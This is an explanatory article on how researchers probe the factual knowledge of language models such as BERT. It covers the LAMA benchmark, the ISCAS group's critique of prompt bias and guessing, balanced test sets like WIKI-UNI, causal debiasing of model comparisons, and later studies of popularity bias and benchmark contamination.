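# Hongyu Lin and ISCAS colleagues on what language models know

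## What is knowledge probing, and who did this work?

Knowledge probing means testing what facts a language model holds by asking it questions or giving it sentences to complete. The practice became popular in 2019, when a team mostly at Facebook proposed that a language model might partly serve as a database of facts. Hongyu Lin, a researcher at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing, belongs to a group that has questioned since 2021 whether the tests behind that proposal measure knowledge. The group later trained models to recognise when they lack an answer.

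### Facts as triples, and sentences with a gap

Databases of facts, called knowledge bases, usually store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). To look up Dante's birthplace, a user leaves the object open, as in (Dante, born-in, X), and the database returns whatever fits. If nobody has entered his birthplace, the database returns nothing.

Filling such a database is laborious. People can type in the facts or run text through a chain of programs that find names, work out which mentions refer to the same person, match each name to a database entry and identify the relation between two entries. These programs often need hand-labelled training examples, and a mistake early in the chain causes errors in later steps.

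A masked language model picks up any facts it has as a by-product of learning to fill in missing words. BERT, the main model discussed here, learned from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. The training procedure hid words at random and adjusted the model's parameters to fill the gaps better. Nobody labelled facts such as birthplaces, but a model that has absorbed something about Dante will do better at filling the gap in "Dante was born in ____", so the procedure favours absorbing such information.

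Researchers query the finished model in the same way. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, use the sentence "Steve Jobs was born in ____". Steve Jobs is the subject, "was born in" is the prompt (the wording that expresses the relation), and a special mask symbol fills the gap where the object belongs. The model reads the whole sentence and computes a list of numbers, h, at the position of the gap. From h it gives every word v in its vocabulary a score, s(v) = w(v)·h + b(v), where w(v) and b(v) are numbers learned in training, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

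p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), summing over all words u in the vocabulary.

The word with the highest probability counts as the answer. Here the researchers hope for "California". "San Francisco" would be more exact, but it is two words and the gap has room for only one.

The formula always ranks some word highest, so it can't return an empty result as a database lookup can. Much of the later argument depends on this.

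### LAMA and the 2019 proposal

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the hidden object in a sentence that expresses the fact. They built a test set of such sentences and called it LAMA, for "language model analysis".

The largest part of LAMA, T-REx, covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, with at most 1,000 facts for each. The team wrote one template by hand for each relation and filled in the subjects. A smaller part, Google-RE, covers dates of birth, places of birth and places of death. ConceptNet supplies common-sense facts, such as "Ravens can ____", where the expected answer is "fly". The last 305 items come from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The team rewrote each question as a statement, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity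 was developed by ____".

The team used only facts whose object was a single token, meaning a word or word fragment that the model handles as a unit. A model with a larger vocabulary has more possible wrong answers, so the team made all the models choose from the same list of roughly 21,000 tokens.

The main score is precision at 1, or P@1. A query scores 1 if the model ranks the correct object first and 0 otherwise. The team averaged these scores within each relation, then across relations. Where a relation allows several correct objects, the scoring removes the other correct ones from the ranking so they do not count against the model. P@10 works the same way, but a query scores 1 if the correct object is anywhere in the top ten.

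In one published example, a small difference in probability determined the P@1 score. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____", the largest BERT model, BERT-large, ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, second. Their log probabilities agree to one decimal place. The query scored 0 at P@1 and 1 at P@10.

Here are the P@1 results for BERT-large beside two of the comparisons that Petroni and colleagues ran, in per cent:

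| Part of LAMA | Facts | Always guessing the commonest answers | Facts extracted from text, with help | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 17.4 |

The team's main evidence was the "facts extracted from text" column, which reports scores for a conventional relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and writes triples. The team gave the extractor sentences already known to state the facts in question, along with an oracle for matching names. With the oracle, the extractor got credit for any triple with the right relation in the right sentence, even if the subject or object was wrong. BERT-large had no such help at test time and scored roughly the same. Without the oracle, the extractor scored 6.1 on T-REx. Giving it more text made no significant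 difference, which led the team to suggest that language models trained on ever more text might one day become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

On the SQuAD items, BERT-large did much worse at P@1 than DrQA, which scored 37.5. DrQA is a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia and extracts answers from the text it retrieves. At P@10 the scores were much closer, with 57.1 for BERT-large and 63.5 for DrQA.

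BERT-large's score of 32.3 is better judged against the baseline of most common answers than against the extractor. That baseline ignores the subject, meaning the person or place in the question, and ranks words by how often they are correct for the relation in the test data. With this advance information about the distribution of answers, it gets 22 per cent of T-REx right. BERT-large beats it by ten points overall, but the margin is very uneven. On the two one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5 and the baseline scored under 2, and it is hard to see how a model could do that while ignoring the subject. On the sixteen many-to-many relations, which hold more than a third of the facts, BERT-large scored 24.3 and the baseline about 22. For those relations, the P@1 figures alone are little evidence of knowledge in the model.

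Petroni and colleagues cautioned that although BERT-large did better than the extractor on Google-RE, "this does not mean it does so for the right reasons", because it could have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects. They also found that the model did better when the object was frequent in its training text, while the frequency of the subject made no such difference. This pattern could mean that the model leans towards common answers, or simply that common things are easier to learn.

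They were more confident in arguing that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. They had noticed that rewording a query could improve or worsen the result, so some other prompt might bring out more knowledge. This argument fails if a prompt can also produce correct answers that the model has no knowledge to support. The ISCAS group investigated that possibility and concluded in its 2021 paper that the prompt shapes BERT's answers more than the facts do.

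### Why a lucky guess is a problem

For the composer Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence second, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. A model could produce that list from an imprecise stored record of Conti's life, or by listing big Italian cities because the name looks Italian. If Florence had ranked above Rome, LAMA would have counted the fact as known in either case.

A correct guess is as good as knowledge to someone who wants only that one answer. But a model that guesses birthplaces is right about people born in large cities and wrong about people born in villages, and the user can't tell from the form of an answer which case it is. The model's test score predicts its accuracy in real use only if real questions have the same mix of answers as the test. A model that knows a fact should also give the same answer when the wording changes, but BERT often does not. In an example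 from *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a survey that members of the ISCAS group wrote two years later (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023), BERT completes "The capital of the U.S. is ____" with Washington, but answers Chicago when "America" replaces "the U.S."

A model can get some test items right without knowing the fact, because the question contains the answer. The survey cites work by Nina Poerner and colleagues on items like this, such as "Apple Watch is produced by ____".

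In their 2021 paper, Cao and colleagues argued that nobody can tell whether a model's prediction is reliable unless someone can explain why the model made it. High probability helps somewhat, since Petroni's team found that BERT-large was often correct when it assigned high probability to an answer. But a model can also assign high probability to an answer because it is common, and a user who sees only the probability cannot tell whether it reflects that or information about the particular person.

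### The group at ISCAS

Lin works in the institute's Chinese Information Processing Laboratory. According to his profile at UCAS, the academy's university, he received his doctorate from ISCAS in 2020 and is a specially appointed associate researcher there. His main interests are large language models, information extraction, and language understanding that draws on knowledge. The profile lists papers up to 2024, so his title may have changed since.

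Boxi Cao is first author of the two papers central to the group's critique: *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) and *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022), which found that a model's bias toward particular wordings can distort comparisons between models. Cao started a doctorate at the laboratory in September 2019, and names Xianpei Han and Le Sun as supervisors on a personal homepage, *Boxi Cao 曹博希*, which has news up to August 2024. Lin, Han and Sun are co-authors of both papers. The UCAS list marks Lin and Han as corresponding authors of the first, and Han and Sun as corresponding authors of the second. The 2021 paper has another co-author from the laboratory and three from a data-quality team at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. Both papers are team work, so it would be a mistake to read their claims as Lin's personal position.

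Han and Sun are the senior figures. According to X-MOL, a Chinese directory of academics, Han has been at ISCAS since 2010 and a full researcher since 2018. Some of Han's early papers, from 2011 and 2012, are about entity linking, the task of deciding which entry in a knowledge base a name in a text refers to. Sun came to the institute as a postdoctoral researcher in 1998 and works on Chinese information processing and search. According to X-MOL, Sun also co-translated Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* into Chinese. Hongyu Lin's author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field, shows that all four were still publishing together in 2026.

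### From extracting facts to doubting them

The group spent years extracting facts from text before it asked whether language models contain them. UCAS lists papers from 2018 and 2019 by Lin, Han, Sun and their colleague Yaojie Lu on finding events in Chinese sentences and recognising names nested inside longer names. This work belongs to information extraction, the field that builds the chain of programs Petroni's team hoped language models might replace. People who build these programs have a professional interest in whether language models can replace them. They also know from practice that a system can score well on one dataset for reasons that do not carry over to the next.

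A 2020 paper with Lin as first author already has the tone of the later work. Its title asks whether fine-tuning a pretrained model can "lead to the promised land" in named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. Several papers on removing bias by causal methods followed in 2021. Two of them, one on name recognition and one on detecting events from few examples, have "causal intervention" in the title. Researchers using such methods draw a diagram of what influences what, find the path along which a misleading signal reaches the prediction, and block it. For example, a model trained on names labeled by dictionary lookup learns the dictionary's biases along with what a name is. The same reasoning applies easily to probing, where the prompt is the obvious source of bias to suspect, and the 2022 paper has "a causal view" in its subtitle. It is a fairly safe inference from the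 dates and shared authors that the probing work grew out of the earlier work on bias.

In the group's 2023 survey of the subject, Cao and colleagues treat a language model as a knowledge-based system and follow knowledge through five stages. A model acquires knowledge from text or structured data and represents it somewhere in its parameters. Researchers then probe for it, edit it when it is wrong or out of date, and apply it, either by querying the model directly or by using it in another task. Cao and colleagues want the stages studied together because a bad measurement in probing misleads everyone working on the later stages. An engineer who trusts an inflated score, for example, will use the model for tasks it cannot support.

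The survey groups the problems with prompt-based probing into three kinds. Results are inconsistent because rewording the prompt changes them, inaccurate because surface clues and prompts that happen to fit the test data inflate them, and unreliable because the model may not be using the relevant knowledge when it answers. The evidence includes the group's own two papers, so the scheme is partly a defence of their earlier work, although they cite many other teams who ran into similar problems. They also see a problem with the obvious alternative, which is to skip the prompt and train a small classifier on the model's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge was in the model or the classifier learned the task by itself.

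The survey gives the 2019 proposal a mixed verdict. It favours language models for construction and coverage, because they need no fixed list of relations or hand-labelling and can learn from anything written down, but it finds knowledge bases better for reliability and interaction. A knowledge base can return a blank, while a language model will, in the survey's words, "always 'guess'". The survey describes rejecting low-probability answers as a naive remedy, and the problem remained open in 2023. Members of the group have continued to work on it, most recently in Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Knowing When to Quit*, which trains models to refuse tasks beyond their ability.

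## Do language models recall facts or guess them?

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* concluded that BERT mostly guesses. Cao and colleagues tested three ways of getting a fact out of BERT-large: a bare prompt, a prompt preceded by example facts, and a prompt preceded by a relevant paragraph. They argue that a bare prompt scores well when it happens to suit the test, that examples mainly show what type of answer to give, and that paragraphs help because they contain the answer. Most of their measurements hold up well, but the conclusion that BERT mostly guesses needs more care, because the same figures show it making real use of the subject named in the prompt.

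### A test set with even answers

LAMA's answers are unevenly distributed, with the five most common covering 48 per cent of the facts for an average relation. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the extreme example of LAMA's continent questions, where 72 per cent of the answers are Antarctica because the questions include so many small islands near it.

Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI to stop common answers from inflating the score. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every answer appears equally often. For each relation, they drew 50,000 facts at random from Wikidata, kept those whose answer was a single token in the model's vocabulary, and counted the facts for each answer. They then dropped every answer whose count was below the median and cut the rest down to the median. If a relation had 40 facts with the answer London, 10 with Oslo and 3 with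 Bergen, the median would be 10, so they would keep 10 facts each for London and Oslo and drop Bergen. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, roughly twice as many as LAMA.

With handwritten prompts, BERT-large's precision at one (P@1), the percentage of prompts for which its top answer was correct, fell from 30.36 on LAMA to 16.47 on WIKI-UNI, yet its answers hardly changed. The five answers it gave most often for each relation made up 58 per cent of its output on LAMA and 52 per cent on WIKI-UNI, even though the five most common correct answers make up only 8 per cent of the correct answers there.

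The team also counted how often BERT gave each answer on each test set and computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of counts, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlation was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were handwritten, mined from text or found by automatic search.

### Hiding the subject

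The team hid the subject as well as the object to find out where the favoured answers came from. They gave BERT "____ was born in ____" and recorded its probabilities for the second gap. The sentence names nobody, so any higher probability for London or Paris must come from the prompt. In more than half of the relations in WIKI-UNI, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with BERT's answers to the full questions. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing" because the prompt sets the probabilities and the subject shifts them moderately.

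Correlations like these show that most of BERT's answers are guesses, but it may still recall a minority of the facts. A student who knew one birthplace in six and wrote "London" or "Paris" for the rest would give a similar mix of answers on any two exams, and on an exam with the names removed.

The team then asked why some prompts score better than others. They compared each prompt's probabilities with the subject hidden to the actual proportions of answers in LAMA, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers o, it is

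KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) · log(P(o) / Q(o)).

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same for every answer, and it grows as they differ more. Handwritten prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and a P@1 of 30.36, mined prompts had 10.40 and 39.49, and automatically searched prompts had 10.27 and 40.36. Cao and colleagues concluded that the "better" prompts fit LAMA's answers more closely but are no better at drawing out knowledge.

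In their most striking example, BERT had to name the places where people worked. It got 11.01 per cent right with the handwritten prompt, "X used to work in ____", and 40.25 per cent right with "X was born in ____", although the second prompt asks about something else. The second prompt also had a lower divergence, 2.21 compared with 19.07. The team thinks "was born in" does better because it steers BERT towards the cities that are common answers in LAMA.

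Most of the advantage of "was born in" may instead come from making clear that the sentence calls for a city. A sentence that starts "She used to work in" can end with "advertising" as easily as with "London". The team's later results support this explanation. When they put ten examples of other people's workplaces in front of the original prompt, its score rose by 26.10 points, to about 37, and the share of answers that were cities rose by 70.55 points, even though none of the examples contained the correct answer. A prompt that makes clear a city is needed also has a lower KL divergence, because the model gives less probability to words that are never correct. A lower divergence therefore doesn't show whether a prompt clarifies the question or merely fits the test.

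At about the same time, another team found stronger evidence of overfitting, meaning a fit to one dataset's quirks. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of a prompt with strings of numbers and tuned those numbers on a separate set of facts. This method, OptiPrompt, raised the LAMA score of BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, from 31.1 to 48.6 per cent. As a control, they tuned prompts for a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which had learned nothing. It still got some facts right, mostly because the tuned prompt made it repeat the most common answer.

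Zhong and her colleagues then split LAMA into easy facts, which a simple model could predict from the tuning data alone, and hard facts, which it could not. Tuning raised accuracy from 41.5 to 75.6 per cent on the easy facts and from 24.3 to 33.0 per cent on the hard ones. Much of the improvement therefore looks like learning from the tuning data. The rest may be better recall, although the team warned that some hard facts might be predictable in ways their controls had missed.

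### Example facts show the type of answer

The second method puts a few known facts, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before the query as examples of the task. With ten random examples, BERT's P@1 on LAMA rose from 30.36 to 36.23. Adding the examples changed the answer from wrong to right for 11.81 per cent of the queries and from right to wrong for 5.94 per cent.

To explain the gain, Cao and colleagues identified the type of answer each relation takes. Wikidata lists Chicago as a big city, and big cities as a kind of city. The team's algorithm moves up this hierarchy from a relation's answers and picks the narrowest type that covers more than 80 per cent of them. Some results are odd, such as "Nostratic languages" (a disputed language family) for official languages, but the types it picks for cities and countries are sensible.

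The examples got BERT to name the right type of answer, such as a city, but did not help it choose the correct one. When the team ranked the correct answer against only candidates of the same type, adding examples improved its rank for 33.05 per cent of queries, left it unchanged for 35.47 per cent and worsened it for 31.47 per cent. The average of 1/rank, which is 1 when the correct answer always comes first, rose only from 0.491 to 0.494.

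This is to be expected, since Obama's birthplace has no bearing on Steve Jobs's. The experiment is more useful for understanding the prompts without examples. On citizenship, "X is ____ citizen" scored 0.00 without examples, and adding them raised the score by 43.37 points. Every corrected answer was also a different type of answer from the one it replaced. The original zero is therefore little evidence about whether BERT associates people with countries, because BERT was not naming countries. For such relations, Petroni's team had a point in arguing that a poor prompt can hide knowledge.

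### Added text helps when it contains the answer

The third method uses a search system to retrieve a document about the subject and puts the document's first paragraph before the query in BERT's input. This raised P@1 from 30.36 to 41.44. The whole gain came from the 45 per cent of queries whose paragraph contained the answer, where P@1 rose from 34.83 to 64.13. For the other queries, it fell from 25.37 to 23.26.

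BERT might have been copying the answer from the paragraph, so the team masked the answer wherever it appeared there. P@1 over all queries was still 35.66, about five points above the bare prompt. The team then checked whether BERT could recover the masked word from the rest of the paragraph. When it could, the masked paragraph raised P@1 from 39.58 to 60.82. When it could not, P@1 rose from 28.84 to 35.83. Cao and colleagues call the first case implicit leakage, meaning that the paragraph reveals the answer even with the word masked.

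But the retrieved paragraphs came from Wikipedia, and BERT trained on Wikipedia, so the test can't show whether BERT restores a missing word by using clues in the paragraph or by recalling a passage from its training data. With no paragraph at all, BERT also did better on these queries (39.58 against 28.84), as one would expect if it had already learned some of the facts.

The result is also much weaker for RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same kind. Full paragraphs raised its P@1 from 23.65 to 31.44, but masked ones raised it only to 24.44. Masked paragraphs helped where RoBERTa could restore the answer (30.50 to 42.37) and made almost no difference where it could not (22.19 to 22.15). However, more than half of the queries had paragraphs that had never contained the answer, and P@1 on those queries fell by 4.23 points, which cancelled most of the gain.

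### How much is left after guessing?

Cao and colleagues treat the drop on WIKI-UNI as evidence against knowledge. The comparison with always giving the commonest answer points the other way:

| P@1, per cent | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 30.36 | 16.47 |
| Commonest answer, same facts | 22.04 | 1.68 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.65 | 13.59 |
| Commonest answer, same facts | 23.93 | 1.84 |

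BERT beats the baseline by about 8 points on LAMA and about 15 on WIKI-UNI. RoBERTa scores just below the baseline on LAMA but seven times the baseline on WIKI-UNI.

On WIKI-UNI, moreover, this baseline is a ceiling for every method that ignores the subject. Suppose a relation has K answers, all equally common, and a guesser gives answer o with probability q(o) whatever the subject. Its expected score is

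Σ q(o) · (1/K), which is at most 1/K,

because the probabilities add up to no more than 1. A strong preference for London gains nothing. Prompt bias alone therefore cannot explain more than about 1.7 of BERT's 16.47 points, and the rest must involve the subject in some way.

The 14-point drop also mixes two causes. BERT gets fewer answers right by luck when the answers are evenly distributed, and WIKI-UNI's facts may be harder. LAMA took its facts from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata facts with Wikipedia text. Cao and colleagues instead sampled Wikidata directly and describe no check that BERT's training text states the facts, so many of them may be missing from it.

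In a direct reply, *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to estimate how much of a model's score comes from prompt bias. It first measures the score from always giving the answer a prompt favours. For BERT-base on LAMA, this was 5.23 per cent out of a total of 37.1 with handwritten prompts, and about 16.5 out of about 49 with prompts tuned by OptiPrompt. Bias was therefore a modest part of the score with handwritten prompts but a large part with tuned ones.

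They then subtracted the bias. They computed h, the list of numbers from which BERT scores every word, once for the full query and once with the subject hidden, and scored the words from the difference:

h(corrected) = h(with subject) − h(subject hidden).

When the subject is hidden in "____ is affiliated with the ____ religion", BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90 per cent. It also answers "Christian" when the subject is Albanians. After the subtraction, it answers "Muslim" for Albanians, which is the answer marked correct in LAMA.

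| P@1, per cent | LAMA, before | LAMA, after | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, handwritten prompts | 38.7 | 32.2 | 22.6 | 26.1 |
| BERT-large, OptiPrompt | 52.4 | 38.6 | 24.8 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, handwritten prompts | 51.9 | 48.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |

These scores are higher than the 2021 scores partly because the models chose from a list of words of the right type. For BERT-large with handwritten prompts, the correction shrinks the gap between the two test sets from 16 points to 6, which suggests that bias accounts for much of the original drop. For Llama 2, a generative model from 2023, a gap of more than 16 points remains. The correction may be incomplete, but rarer facts in WIKI-UNI would also produce a large remaining gap.

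Xu and colleagues concluded that language models still have the potential to serve as knowledge bases. For now this is a hope about better models, since even the corrected Llama 2 gets two out of three WIKI-UNI questions wrong.

BEAR, the balanced test set that Wiland and colleagues built, avoids the rarest entries by favouring subjects with well-read Wikipedia pages. It also drops the rule that answers must be a single token. The researchers put each candidate answer into the sentence and count the version to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Wiland and colleagues complain that seven relations supply over half of WIKI-UNI's facts, although this matters little for a score that averages over relations. BERT-large still did poorly on BEAR, but the 19.9 per cent it got right was well above the 4.7 per cent for random choice. Llama 2 13B, a larger generative model,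 got 66.9 per cent right.

### Recall, association and reliability

A model can use the subject of a question without knowing the fact. If BERT has only learned which words appear together, as Petroni's team suspected, it may answer "California" to any question about Steve Jobs and a place. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to measure such shortcuts. The ideal test, retraining BERT on altered text, was impractical, so they drew a diagram of what influences what and compared closely matched cases, adjusting for the other influences in the diagram. For example, they compared the object that appears most often alongside a subject with the second most frequent one.

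BERT-large's chance of predicting an object rose by about 20 percentage points if the object was the word that occurred most often with the subject, by about 9 if it was the word that occurred most often with the prompt, and by about 4 if the exact sentence appeared in the training text. BERT's stronger shortcut is therefore the association between subject and object. Balancing the answers does not remove that association, so it may account for some of BERT's score on WIKI-UNI.

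These estimates assume that the diagram leaves out nothing important, an assumption Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they cannot test. The pattern also varies between models. In a RoBERTa-base model they trained themselves, the prompt mattered more (about 17 points) than the subject (about 6).

They add that a model should sometimes guess. If the training text never mentions where Enrico Fermi was born, an Italian city is a sensible guess from his name, but if the text states his birthplace, guessing from the name is a failure to learn. WIKI-UNI can't distinguish these cases because nobody checked which of its facts were in BERT's training text.

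Later work suggests that the same model recalls some facts and guesses others. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 correct answers that other researchers had treated as recall by GPT-2 XL, an early generative model. They judged that 510 probably relied on surface cues, such as a person's name or a prompt wording that favours one answer whatever the subject. They also built cleaner sets of examples, including prompts about invented people, for whom a consistent answer could only come from such cues. When they traced the computation, the middle layers of the network mattered most for recalled facts, while the late layers were critical for guesses and answers based on cues.

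The 2021 results support the conclusion that BERT is not a reliable knowledge base. It answered about one in six of WIKI-UNI's questions correctly, and its LAMA score would have led a user to expect almost twice as many. Its probabilities are also a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) found in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* that BERT-large's confidence on BEAR differed from its accuracy by 45 percentage points on average, against 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging over five wordings of each question cut BERT's gap to 20 points, which is still large. But the 2021 experiments do not show that BERT has no knowledge, because they do not show that its whole margin over the baseline comes from names and loose associations.

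### Do generative models guess in the same way?

Cao and colleagues tested only masked language models and left generative models, which write text word by word, for later work. The corrected Llama 2 scores show some prompt bias in one generative model. *LM-PUB-QUIZ* (2024) gives a small example of such bias fading as accuracy rises. It uses BEAR's continent questions, where each continent is the correct answer equally often. GPT-2 got 62 per cent right and answered Europe too often. Mistral 7B got 98 per cent right, so its answers had to be spread almost evenly.

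In the newest test, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions and varied only the wrong options. In one version, all three wrong options are more famous than the correct answer, measured by Wikipedia page views, and in another all three are less famous. Across 22 open models, they report a strong negative correlation (−0.86 on one dataset) between being right and choosing a famous option in the first version. That figure is weak evidence that models favor famous options, because any wrong answer in that version is more famous than the correct one.

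Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the results are mixed. On the same dataset, Llama 3 8B answered 45.5 per cent of questions correctly when the wrong options were famous and 44.9 per cent when they were obscure. Three other open models also did no worse with famous wrong options. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 67.3 per cent with obscure wrong options to 58.7 with famous ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 64.6 to 55.4. Fame seems to mislead these stronger models, although they still answer more questions correctly than the open ones.

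Abdallah and colleagues also included questions where the correct choice was "None of the above". The open models picked it 11 per cent of the time and the most famous name 34 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between models. On one dataset, Qwen2.5 7B got 3.2 per cent of these questions right and DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 68.6 per cent.

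## Can a prompt-based test show which model knows more?

Developers mostly use test scores to compare models. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* that a model can score higher on a LAMA-style test because it knows more, or because the wording of the prompt, the names in the question or the choice of training text happen to suit it. They proposed averaging over many wordings, which makes rankings much more stable but not necessarily correct. Rankings of newer models mostly stay the same when prompts are reworded, but they can still change depending on how knowledge is defined.

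### Confounders and backdoor paths

Machine-learning algorithms are usually compared by training them on the same data and scoring them on the same test, so a difference in scores comes from the algorithms. Pretrained language models, however, are often trained on different text. BERT's training data included Wikipedia and GPT-2's did not, while the facts in the LAMA benchmark come from Wikidata and Wikipedia. BERT's higher score on LAMA could therefore reflect its design or its training data.

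Cao and colleagues used a causal graph to separate such possibilities, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. Suppose pupils with private tutors get higher marks. Tutoring may help, but wealthy parents are also more likely to hire tutors and to buy books that raise marks. Wealth is then a confounder, a common cause of tutoring and marks.

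The route tutoring ← wealth → marks is a backdoor path, a non-causal route from the supposed cause to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. It links tutoring with marks even if tutoring has no effect on them. A researcher can block it by comparing tutored and untutored pupils of equal wealth, then averaging the differences over all levels of wealth.

In probing, the route of interest runs from the model to its score. The model and a prompt together form a predictor, such as BERT plus "was born in", and the predictor's answers to the test items produce the score. The team found three backdoor paths beside this route:

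| Bias | Backdoor path |
|---|---|
| Preferred prompts | model ← training text ← common usage → prompt → predictor → score |
| Preferred names | model ← training text ← common usage → worded test items → score |
| Training overlap | model ← training text ← source of the text → source of the test facts → test facts → worded test items → score |

### How much the three biases matter

To measure the effect of prompts, the team wrote at least five equivalent ones for each of 32 LAMA relations, excluding many-to-many relations. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BART, a model trained to repair damaged text. For the relation between people and the languages they speak, BERT-large's P@1 ranged from 3.90 to 65.44 per cent depending on the prompt, and BART-large's from 0.22 to 71.94 per cent.

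The ranking of the four models changed with the prompt on 31 of the 32 relations. For "owned by", four prompts produced three different winners and three different losers. Averages over all the relations are steadier:

| P@1, per cent | Worst prompts | LAMA's prompts | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.45 | 39.08 | 46.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.64 | 32.27 | 41.35 |
| BART-large | 16.21 | 27.68 | 38.93 |
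| GPT2-xl | 11.19 | 24.19 | 33.52 |

BERT comes first and GPT-2 last in every column, but this ranking holds only if the models get equally suitable prompts. GPT-2 with its best prompts beats BERT with its worst prompts by ten points.

The team collected up to five names per subject from Wikidata and counted how often a model's answer stayed the same when the name changed. All four models averaged below 40 per cent. BERT-large gives Beijing as the capital of China but Bangkok as the capital of "Cathay", an old name for China. That error may show only that BERT-large does not associate "Cathay" with China. The measure also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as an inconsistency, so it does not distinguish unstable knowledge from ignorance.

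To test the effect of training text, the team trained BERT and GPT-2 further on 99,000 sentences from web text, the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA's facts, or a mixture of the two.

| P@1, per cent | BERT-base | GPT2-base | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.13 | 16.88 | 20.25 |
| Web text only | 30.54 | 15.22 | 15.32 |
| LAMA's Wikipedia passages only | 40.15 | 26.82 | 13.33 |

The team compared the top and bottom rows and concluded that differences in training text contribute to BERT's lead. The middle row weakens this argument. Training on web text without any of LAMA's passages lowered BERT's score more than GPT-2's, which accounts for most of the narrowing. Replacing the web text with LAMA's passages raised both scores by about ten points and narrowed the gap by only two more. Overlap with the test clearly inflates scores, but this experiment can't show how much of BERT's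 lead it explains, because brief extra training doesn't expose GPT-2 to all the text BERT was trained on earlier.

Whether the overlap is a bias depends on the question. BERT's training on Wikipedia is a confounder for a researcher asking which design learns facts better, but it may just be the reason BERT can state more facts if a user is comparing the finished models. Cao and colleagues make a related point when they urge evaluators to decide whether they are assessing the architecture, the training text or both.

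### Averaging over wordings

The proposed remedy works like the comparison of pupils at each level of wealth. For a model m and a relation r, the adjusted performance E is

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x), where the sum is over prompts p and worded test items x.

do(M = m) means that the evaluator sets the model to m, regardless of what would normally influence that choice. In practice, the evaluator tests every model with many prompts and names and averages the results, using the same weights P(p, x) for each model. Nobody can list all valid wordings, so the team sampled some and weighted them equally.

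An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models get these percentages of birthplaces right:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "was born in" | 60 | 50 |
| "is a native of" | 20 | 45 |
| "came into the world in" | 25 | 40 |
| Average with equal weights | 35 | 45 |

An evaluator who uses only "was born in" will put A ahead by ten points. The average puts B ahead by ten.

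The team checked the method on eight models. They drew 1,000 random sets of 20 relations, ranked the models on each set and counted how often the most common complete ranking appeared. It appeared in 5.5 per cent of the sets when they picked prompts and names at random each time, and in 68.5 per cent when they averaged. With LAMA's original prompts and names, it appeared in 25.5 per cent. This last figure is the fairer baseline because evaluators normally use one set of prompts, and averaging still improves on it greatly.

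However, a steady ranking can be wrong. For example, ranking the models by name length would score 100 per cent on this measure. The team had no independent record of what each model knew, so they could not check whether the averaged ranking was more accurate. The improvement also does little to confirm the causal graph, because averaging steadies noisy measurements whatever the source of the noise.

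Equal weighting is also an assumption, because the formula doesn't determine how much each prompt should count. If eight in ten users write "was born in" and the rest split evenly between the other two prompts, A averages 52.5 and B 48.5, so A is the better choice for those users.

Finally, new prompts and names don't change the facts LAMA tests, so a model trained on the passages those facts came from keeps its advantage. Later studies of contamination, meaning test material in the training data, show that such an advantage can survive rewording. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that models trained on reworded test questions could match GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model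 Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They also found that no single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the reworded duplicates already in Olmo's training data.

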